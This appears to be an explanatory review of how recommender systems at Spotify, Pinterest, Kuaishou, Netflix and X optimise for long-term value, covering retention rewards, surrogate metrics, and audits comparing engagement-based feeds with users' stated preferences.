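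A gain of 1.7% from reordering one row is substantial, and it shows that the new listening did not all replace listening to other podcasts. It may still have replaced music, since the reported measures cover only podcasts. By 2024 Spotify was using the method for hundreds of millions of listeners. The company had not yet tested recommendations of shows that people already knew, where both subtracted terms matter. An analysis of past listening suggested that such reminders often have the most effect on people who have not listened much lately, even though recent listeners are more likely to press play.

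Pinterest has tried a similar idea without reinforcement learning. When a user saves an image and later goes back to it, Jiang and colleagues credit the original recommendation. They count clicks on the saved image within a week, which follow about 9% of saves. They also count some same-day views. The ranking model then predicts which images a user will save and revisit. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The effect is small, but it is on use of the whole service, which Spotify did not report.

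### Kuaishou and the time until the next visit

Kuaishou took a more direct approach and based the reward on how soon users return. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called reinforcement learning for user retention (RLUR). It models recommendation as a request-based decision process, in which each step is a request for six videos and the process continues from one visit to the next. The system records the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again, and is trained to minimise the discounted sum of these times.

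Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each video, including how long they will watch and whether they will like it, comment or follow its creator. At each request, the policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, and the system shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums of these predictions. This is engagement ranking, but a learned policy sets the weights for each user and moment, whereas staff set them at X.

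Cai and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 within a visit and 0.95 between visits. The length of a visit therefore doesn't affect the weight of the gap that follows it, as it would if they discounted at every step. A gap ten visits later still has about 60% of its full weight.

The gaps are noisy, because holidays and news events also affect when people open an app. The system therefore divides each gap by a rough prediction of it. To make the prediction, it takes a cut-off time that 60% of gaps fall below and multiplies it by the user's estimated chance of staying away longer than that. Suppose the cut-off is 20 hours. The prediction is 5 hours for a frequent user with a 25% chance of exceeding it, and 15 hours for an occasional user with a 75% chance. A 10-hour gap then counts as 2 for the frequent user, which is bad, and about 0.67 for the occasional user, which is good. The system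 caps this ratio at 3. It also trains separate policies for more and less active users, so that the most active do not dominate learning.

Because RLUR can measure the gap between a user's visits only when the user returns, hours or days later, it also learns from immediate rewards: watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user states. A separate value function estimates these rewards. The policy is trained to increase them while shortening the gaps, so it optimises a mixture of engagement and retention.

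In the live test, Kuaishou compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method, which searches for good ranking weights by trying many settings and keeping the best. After about 100 days, the differences had levelled off at:

| Measure | Change with RLUR |
|---|---|
| How often users opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Users returning the next day | +0.053% |
| Users returning on the seventh day | +0.063% |

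Cai and colleagues regard a change of 0.01% in retention as statistically significant on such a platform. Most of the improvement came between days 80 and 100, and they do not explain the jump. The test also changed the learning method, the reward and the degree of personalisation together, so it cannot show how much the longer horizon contributed.

In one experiment, 58.7% of simulated users returned the next day with the cross-entropy method and 59.6% with a basic version of RLUR that considered only the next gap between visits. Counting later gaps raised the share to 60.1%, and adding the immediate rewards and the other refinements raised it to 61.8%. In that simulator, looking past the next visit helped less than these improvements to the learning method.

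Users' behaviour also changes while the system learns. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *AURO* that the average chance of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in the next, a swing at least 200 times the size of RLUR's effect. A control group cancels such swings in a live test, but when a policy learns from both weeks, they can be wrongly credited to its choices. AURO adds a component meant to detect changes in conditions. In a two-week test with 25 million daily users, it raised average seven-day retention by 0.138 per thousand, plus or minus 0.089, compared with RLUR.

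### Effects that bypass the recommended item

Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations probably have indirect effects, such as annoying users, but their model leaves these out to keep the system simple. Suppose two podcasts have the same chance of a listen and the same stickiness, but one has a banner so unpleasant that 1 user in 100 closes the app. Both podcasts get the same score, because the lost listening would have gone to other shows, which the score doesn't count.

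Substitution causes the opposite error. If a new podcast gains 20 days of listening and an old favourite loses 15, the user listens to podcasts on at most a few more days, but the formula credits the recommendation with all 20. Pinterest had a related problem when it began to penalise images that people opened and abandoned within a second. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, results on the home feed improved, but the change took engagement from other parts of the service, and retention among less active users fell. The company fixed this by lowering the threshold to half a second for those users and retuning the penalty. It found the problem only because it measured for longer and beyond the home feed.

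A habit model can also miss benefits. If a podcast introduces someone to a subject and leads them to five other shows, it gets credit only for the days they listen to that podcast. A single long interview that a listener remembers for years counts as one day, while a two-minute daily bulletin can count as 60.

The stickiness model also undercounts the loss when people leave the service altogether. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects...*, warn that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet reduce total value because users leave. If 100 people each listen for 60 minutes a week and a change drives away five without affecting the rest, the average among those who remain is still 60 minutes, but the total falls from 6,000 minutes to 5,700. If people who discovered a show tended to leave, the stickiness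 model would reflect some of that loss, because their later days would count as zero, but it would not count the music and other podcasts they also stopped playing.

Kuaishou's reward can capture many of these effects, because an annoyed user may stay away longer whatever the cause. But the policy can act only through its eight weights, so it cannot favour videos that bring people back for a reason that none of the eight predictions reflects. The cap of 3 also means that a month's absence may bring no larger a penalty than an absence of a few days, and Cai and colleagues describe no separate penalty for a user who never returns. A short gap doesn't show that the last visit was worthwhile either, since the user may simply check the app often.

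RLUR also leaves the attribution problem largely unsolved. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on RLUR, note in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* that RLUR was not designed to show how each interaction affects retention. Their alternative scores a whole visit by multiplying a retention reward by a term that grows with immediate engagement. It trains the policy to produce visits in proportion to their scores, which passes some of the retention reward back to each step.

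They tested this in two ranking stages of a large video platform. Next-day retention rose by 0.015% in one and did not change significantly in the other, but among less active users it rose in both, by 0.069% and 0.056%. Watch time, the immediate part of the reward, rose by 0.558% and 0.224%.

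## Early signals that stand in for long-term value

Spotify can credit a recommendation with 60 days of listening because it has thousands of past discoveries to learn from. A team testing whether a new ranking formula will keep people on a service has no such history for the formula, and can rarely run a long enough test to find out. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a test at three days to three months. The paper grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It mainly considers how to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users six months later. Statisticians call an early outcome used in this way a surrogate.

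### From medical trials to the surrogate index

Medical researchers faced this problem first. A trial of a heart drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that responds sooner. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

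In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a valid surrogate must meet. Once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the final outcome. If A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, then

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

The heart drugs did not meet this condition. Patients whose heartbeats were regular because of a drug had a different risk of death than patients whose heartbeats were equally regular without one.

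The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang extended the idea to many early outcomes at once, which they combine into a surrogate index. The procedure has three steps:

1. In past data, where the late outcome is already known, fit a model μ(S, X) that predicts Y from the early outcomes S and from X, what was known about each person beforehand.
2. Run a short randomised experiment and record S and X for everyone in it.
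3. Apply the model to each person and compare the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ(S, X) with the change − average μ(S, X) without it

Suppose past data show that each extra visit in a user's first week is associated with 0.5 more units of long-term value, however the company defines it. If a new ranking raises average first-week visits from 2.00 to 2.10, the index estimates a gain of 0.05 units per user. This estimate is available after one week instead of six months.

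*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this estimate. The experiment must assign the change at random, given what was known about each person beforehand. Prentice's condition must hold. The estimate also requires comparability, meaning that early outcomes must predict late ones in the experiment the same way they did in the past data.

### When the surrogate rises and value falls

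Now suppose that the company tests extra notifications instead of a new ranking. They too add 0.10 visits per user, so the index again predicts a gain of 0.05. But the notifications also annoy people, which lowers long-term value by 0.08 units directly. The true effect is

0.10 × 0.5 − 0.08 = −0.03

A company that relies on the index will launch a change that raises the index but reduces long-term value, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Prentice's condition fails because two users who each visited three times differ in value if one of them came only because of repeated phone notifications. A larger test would not reveal the mistake, since it would only estimate the false gain of 0.05 more precisely.

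Adding another surrogate might correct the error. Suppose the notifications lead an extra 2% of users to switch notifications off, and users who did so in the past were worth 4 units less than similar users who did not. An index that includes this outcome subtracts 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 and gives the right answer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that Prentice's condition becomes easier to defend as an index includes more early outcomes. But the company has to think of recording signs of annoyance, and those signs have to appear before the test ends.

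The 0.5 is also doubtful, because it comes from comparing frequent visitors with occasional ones, who differ in other ways, such as how much free time they have. If free time explains 0.4 of the 0.5, a visit the company brings about is worth only 0.1, and the index overstates its value fivefold even if nobody is annoyed. Researchers at the music service Pandora checked for this kind of error using a 21-month experiment on how many ads to play. They compared its results with estimates from several methods that rely on ordinary user data, including some with extensive statistical controls. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

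Comparability can fail once a team starts optimising the surrogate. A participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to.

### How often early results mislead

Even so, early results usually lead to the same conclusion as later ones. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early and later results for 1,098 versions of the Netflix service from 200 past experiments. They used the simplest kind of surrogate, the early value of the same measure they wanted to predict. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time.

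That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes to a mature product have no detectable effect. If 5% of changes were real improvements, a rule of never launching anything would also be right 95% of the time. The surrogate identified only 65% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, but the longer test rarely contradicted its conclusions.

A richer index can do better when the early version of a measure predicts long-term value poorly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used such an index to decide which subscribers to The Boston Globe should get discounts. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing subscribers by one to six months' revenue alone did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing practice.

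The workshop's participants agreed that reversals of sign are rare, but thought them more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Sigerson and colleagues collected several examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
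| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

The Facebook case is the notification example in reverse. All three cases concern quality, which is a large part of what a recommender is supposed to estimate, so a low overall rate of reversals is only somewhat reassuring. The evidence for that low rate is also selective, because companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early and keep long tests for their most important changes.

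### Ads that people learn to ignore

Advertising on Google's search pages is an older case in which short-run revenue was a misleading guide to long-term value. Adding ads raises revenue at once, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually stop looking at them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) of Google called this ads blindness. To measure it, they showed two groups of users different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned during the first period.

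Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects in these experiments followed a simple curve, steep at first and then levelling off, although on mobile phones the learned effect was still growing after many weeks. Some made-up numbers show what such a curve does to a short test. Suppose a company shows 10% more ads, and users respond by clicking each ad less often. The drop eventually reaches 12% and follows

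drop after t days = 12% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

After two weeks the drop is only 2.5%, and revenue is up by about 7%. Revenue falls back to its starting level around day 85 and ends up about 3% below it. A company that decides after two weeks, or even two months, adds the ads and eventually loses money.

Google used its results to build a model that predicts the learned effect from measures available early, such as the relevance of the ads. It also halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, a change it would probably have rejected if it had tested only short-run revenue. Learning can also be slow. In Pandora's experiment, the effects of a change in advertising could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months.

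### Learning what a signal is worth from past experiments

A company that has run many long experiments can use them, rather than comparisons between frequent and occasional visitors, to estimate what each early signal is worth. If past changes that added visits also tended to add long-term value, that is evidence about the value of visits the company caused.

But chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose the treatment group happens to contain more people with free time. They visit more both this week and in six months, so the experiment overstates both the early and the late effect. Across many small experiments, these errors can create an apparent relationship between the two effects, even if none of the changes did anything. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in half, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The true effects are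 the same in both halves, but the errors are independent.

Netflix used past experiments to build a new measure for judging changes, a weighted sum of several early signals. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares it with the company's previous measure on 123 earlier tests, which Netflix chose because they resembled the tests it expected to run next. The new measure performed better. Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. Few companies have enough long experiments to do this. The workshop's participants also warned that a surrogate learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, may mislead badly when a team applies it to another, such as ranking.

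### Pinterest's downstream rewards

A surrogate used as a reward comes under much more optimisation pressure than one that staff use only to evaluate finished changes, because a large platform may run tens of thousands of experiments a year while its recommender makes billions of choices.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest chose its rewards by checking candidates against later behaviour. Its analysts took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and recorded what they did on a particular day. They then looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people made that change. Given one person who made it and one who did not, a model based on this behaviour could tell them apart 65–70% of the time, compared with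 50% for guessing.

The analysts found that clicking on images and browsing lightly across many categories predicted less use later, although both had seemed to predict more in the unadjusted data. People who see more images also click more, so the analysts divided each person's actions by the number of images seen and compared the result with that person's recent norm. Saving images and following long trails from one image to related ones still predicted more use after this adjustment, so Pinterest built its main reward on those.

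This still compares people who chose to behave differently, so it has all the problems of the free-time example. Pinterest's live tests are better evidence. Adding predictions of deeper sessions to the home feed's ranking formula raised the number of weekly active users by about 0.1%. Another reward, for engaging with an image unlike any of the user's established interests, raised the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%. These systems don't need reinforcement learning. The ranking model predicts the downstream reward, and the company tunes the weight of that prediction so that immediate engagement stays roughly level.

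Jiang and colleagues rewarded images that people save and revisit, so they had to define a revisit. On the day after saving an image, 19.5% of users saw it again on their own page, but many may only have scrolled past. Only 7.7% tapped on it, and tapping was more closely associated with activity over the following month than seeing the image was. The team therefore counted taps for a week, but counted sightings only on the day of saving.

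The choice affected which topics did well. People save many images about health, parenting and crafts but return to relatively few of them. In the live test, saves rose most in topics with high predicted rates of saving and revisiting, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to fall in those with low rates, such as finance and health. Someone who saves an exercise routine, learns it and does it every morning doesn't need to open the image again. The recommendation then gets no credit for a revisit, although it may have been among the most useful that person received.

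### Filling in missing survey answers

Asking people directly avoids some of this guesswork, but few of them answer. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* how Google added survey answers to the reward of a candidate generator on a large, unnamed platform. The survey asked users to give one to five stars to something they had recently watched or read. About 2% responded, and only one in thousands of recorded interactions came with a rating. The ratings still contained new information, because people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

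To fill the gaps, the team trained an imputation network, which predicts the probability p that a user would give an item four or five stars. The reward for that item is then

engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and otherwise 0

Suppose a user would watch a video with p = 0.6 for 20 minutes and one with p = 0.9 for 10 minutes. Multiplying minutes by p without the cut-off gives rewards of 12 and 9, so the video the user would probably like less still gets the higher reward. With the cut-off, the rewards are 0 and 9. In live tests, both versions reduced unsatisfying viewing, but only the one with the cut-off significantly increased satisfying viewing.

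Most of the ratings were high, perhaps because people are more willing to answer a survey about something they enjoyed. A model could therefore score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied. The team gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions.

The live test ran for over a month and used the same recommender, with a reward based only on engagement, as the control. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Users also disliked 1.11% fewer items and dismissed 3.03% fewer. These two falls are a useful check because the imputation network was not trained on dislikes or dismissals. Google's main measure, "satisfied engagement", rose by 0.23%, but it depends on a separate model's predictions of survey answers.

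Survey answers of this kind narrow the gap between what people do and what they say they want, but do little to address delayed rewards. Each rating concerns one item shortly after the user saw it, and someone can give every video five stars and still regret spending the evening watching them. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey that asks people whether they intend to come back for similar content, and a ranking system that uses predictions of their answers.

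### Netflix's proxy rewards

Useful feedback on Netflix's recommendations can take weeks to arrive. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's recommender as a bandit trained on a proxy reward, which might combine whether a member plays a title, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. Pan and colleagues consider it impractical to optimise for retention alone, and they warn that optimising hard for clicks can promote clickbait.

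The system would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles if it waited for complete feedback, but ignoring late feedback would bias it towards whatever people finish quickly. Suppose half the people who start a film finish it that night, while 60% of those who start a series finish it after several weeks. If finishing earns a reward of 1, the film averages 0.5 on the first day and the series 0. Netflix instead predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far, so the series can get a reward close to 0.6 straight away. The predictions improve as more real feedback arrives.

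The reward for a bandit algorithm's choice can include events that happen weeks later, even though the algorithm does not plan ahead. Netflix's system can therefore take into account that a member finishes a series next month, but it cannot account for how today's recommendation changes the value of tomorrow's.

Pan and colleagues also report that models that earn a higher proxy reward on past data often produce no improvement in live tests, or even worsen measures of long-term satisfaction. They attribute this to a reward that is not fully aligned with satisfaction. Netflix responds by revising the reward and testing again. This process depends on live measures that can detect the harm, and those measures also come from tests of limited length.

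### Why people come back

Most of these companies check their early signals against retention or measures close to it, but retention is itself a proxy. People may open an app every day because they value it, because they find it hard to stop, or because their friends and customers use nothing else, and all of them count as retained users. Pinterest found that people came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. It treated this as a sign of long-term value, although for someone trying to use the app less it would be a sign of failure.

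Retention is also a poor measure of quality when people have nowhere else to go. Bing's users came back less often after the company made its results worse, but they could take their searches to Google. If Bing had been the only search engine, they might have kept coming back and searched more.

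## How engagement differs from what users say they want

Clicks, watch time and return visits record what people do, which reflects impulse, habit and irritation as well as what they think best. A recommender therefore cannot learn what people value simply by observing them. Even a small influence from impulse, habit or irritation matters when a system ranks millions of items and shows only the top few.

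### Selecting the top items

Suppose an item's engagement score is the sum of its value to the user and an unrelated pull, such as outrage or curiosity about how a clip ends:

engagement = value + pull

Suppose also that value and pull both follow a normal distribution around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Pull then accounts for four-fifths of the variance in scores (2² out of 1² + 2²) and, on average, for four-fifths of any given score. An item that scores 5 has an expected value of

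5 × 1²/(1² + 2²) = 1

and an expected pull of 4. About 13% of the items with this score are worth less to the user than the average item.

Ranking by engagement still beats random selection in this example. The top 1% of items by engagement have an average value of about 1.2, compared with 0 for random items. But the top 1% by value average about 2.7, so ranking by engagement delivers less than half the possible gain. It also selects items with high pull, averaging 4.8. More engagement data would not help, because the example already assumes the system measures engagement perfectly.

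The outcome is worse if items that provoke outrage tend to have low value. When the correlation between value and pull is −0.5, an item's score does not predict its value. At −0.6, an item that scores 5 is worth about 0.4 less than the average item, so the user would be better off with a random feed.

### Impulses and considered preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give a behavioural explanation of why engagement can differ from what users want. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The empty bowl doesn't show whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

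In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with an impulsive side and a considered side watches one item after another. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Watching each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

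The considered side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring no value but still cost W each. This gives

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered side can predict all this, so the user does not open the app at all if the benefit would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

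| Moreishness p | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement as it made its content more moreish, until the user suddenly quit. Just before that point, engagement peaks at an average of 20 items per session, and the user's benefit is zero. The platform could reach the same average by keeping moreishness (p) at 0 and improving the content until q rises to 0.95, which would give the user a benefit of 20.

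Moreish content is not always bad, since it may also be worth more to users. If v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit is greatest when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.95, when sessions last nearly 30 items and the benefit is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. For example, a long series of tutorials may hold people's interest for longer but give them less per item than one short video that would have been enough.

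The platform in this model is meant to help its users and fails only because it misinterprets their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. A longer horizon would not solve it either. A reinforcement learning system that counted future visits would avoid driving the user away, but if its reward were items watched, it would increase viewing until just before the user would stop returning. In the model, a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small. Real users may also underestimate how long they will stay, so they could keep returning even if the visits leave them worse off.

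The model assumes that users' considered preferences are the ones that count. This is a judgement about people's interests, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### When people get what they ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared actual and ideal preferences in a preregistered experiment, with the predictions and analysis plan published beforehand. First, 898 people rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both preferences. In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Most then received a recommendation from the other ten, based on either their predicted actual preferences or their predicted ideal ones, and the rest received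 a random article.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. Of those recommended the article they were predicted to actually want (the "actual" group), 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those recommended the article they were predicted to ideally want (the "ideal" group). Everyone then read the recommended article, so the ratings include people who had chosen not to read it. On seven-point scales, the "actual" group enjoyed the article more (4.02 against 3.52), but the "ideal" group felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). The "ideal" group was also willing to pay about 19% more for the service.

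This is causal evidence that optimising for clicks can leave people feeling worse off. But people also enjoyed the more clickable articles more, and a recommender should not necessarily ignore that. The experiment covered one article per person from a list of ten, so it cannot show how people would feel after months of such recommendations. The "ideal" group said they were slightly more likely to use the service again (3.48 against 3.30), but Khambatta and colleagues did not measure whether they would.

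### The Twitter audit

Two audits, one of Twitter and one of its successor X, compare a live feed with what its users say they value. Both examine engagement-based ranking, but neither isolates the effects of reinforcement learning.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for a preregistered study. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

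The chronological tweets act as a control for people's own choices. If someone follows angry accounts, both sets will contain angry tweets, and only the difference between them reflects the algorithm. The main differences, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
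| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm made the feed considerably angrier but barely increased how much people wanted to see its tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same kind of ranking makes people spend more time on the service, so the algorithm looked much better when judged by time spent than by users' own answers. Participants still slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. The clear conflict between engagement and stated preference was in political tweets, where anger rose most, by 0.75 standard deviations.

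Participants' politics could have biased their judgements of whether a tweet was angry or hostile, but Milli and colleagues found similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it cannot show whether the changes in readers' feelings last. The algorithm influences even the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

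### X's feed and its users' values

The more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. The 404 Media article about ragebait was based on this study. Participants answered questions about their general values instead of individual tweets, in a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. A language model then labelled which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed.

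The team ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and compared that ranking with two others. The first ranked the values by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the person followed. Its average correlation with the person's own ranking was 0.302, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). The second ranked the values by how much each one raised a post's chance of moving from those accounts into the algorithmic "For You" feed. Its average correlation with the person's own ranking was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well.

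X's algorithm favoured posts that expressed rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability. The correlation with users' values was negative among Democrats (−0.229) and close to zero among Republicans (−0.041). In a preregistered replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The finding that X's feed conflicts with its users' values therefore holds mainly for Democrats, and even for them the correlation is modest.

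Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. Over the 24 hours after the team collected the feeds, participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to argue. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and an algorithm with such weights could treat an argument as a strong sign of interest and show the user more posts to argue with.

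This explanation is plausible but untested, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements. If that share applies to the 961 labelled engagements, the explanation is based on about 65 replies. X also changes the weights. In the code it published in August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much as a like, and the audit took place between the two releases.

According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, people react more readily to posts they disagree with than to ones they agree with. The study's data support a narrower claim, because people gave likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, mainly to posts that matched their values.

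### Feeds built from stated values

If engagement is an uncertain guide, a feed ranked by what people say they value should look different. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments to test whether people could recognise such a feed, using the same list of 19 values. In each trial, they took up to about 270 posts from a participant's "For You" feed on X and made two feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by values.

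In the first experiment, 141 participants each had a feed ranked by one value they held strongly, and they picked it in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 participants set their own value weights with sliders and picked the value-ranked feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for people who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more, so a feed that balances several values is harder to recognise.

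Across 188 feeds that participants had re-ranked, the average correlation (Kendall's τ) with X's order was only 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. X's order was therefore nearly unrelated to the values people had asked for. This isn't evidence that X works against those values, and X had already chosen the posts that both feeds drew on. Recognising a feed also doesn't mean preferring it, and the experiments did not test whether people would be happier with the value-ranked version after a month.

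*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a sharper divergence in a much smaller study of 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with low-quality news but given that kind of content at most one coin, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

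In the interviews, each participant built an ideal news feed from 15 Facebook posts for one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) rather than for themselves. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations, so participants tended to rank high-engagement posts lower.

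Participants most often gave balance and accuracy as the reasons for their choices. But the researchers had deliberately included contrasting posts, such as conspiracy theories alongside fact-checks, so those choices were more likely to conflict with engagement than in an ordinary feed. Four of the 20 still built something close to the engagement feed. Two of them were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site, and the other two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

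### Agreement with one's own side

A feed based on stated preferences may show people more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking about 20 tweets for each participant based on whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

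The pool of tweets may be partly to blame. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them, and a pool of 20 may not have included many civil tweets from political opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, out-group hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. Stanford University reports that Epstein has a similar concern, that feeds based on values could do little more than echo personal tastes.

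The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, built feeds with about as much political variety as the engagement feed. They were choosing for someone else, and 30% of them were independents. People may want balance in a feed they design for another person but reject individual tweets from opponents in their own. If so, a platform that optimises stated preferences would get quite different feeds depending on whether it asked users to design a feed for someone else or to rate tweets in their own.

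### Users as well as algorithms

If people engage more with lower-quality material even where no algorithm ranks it, ranking algorithms cannot fully explain that engagement. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed nearly 11 million posts, most from January 2024, that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They rated each site's quality by combining the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics, then compared different posts by the same user so that popular accounts would not distort the result.

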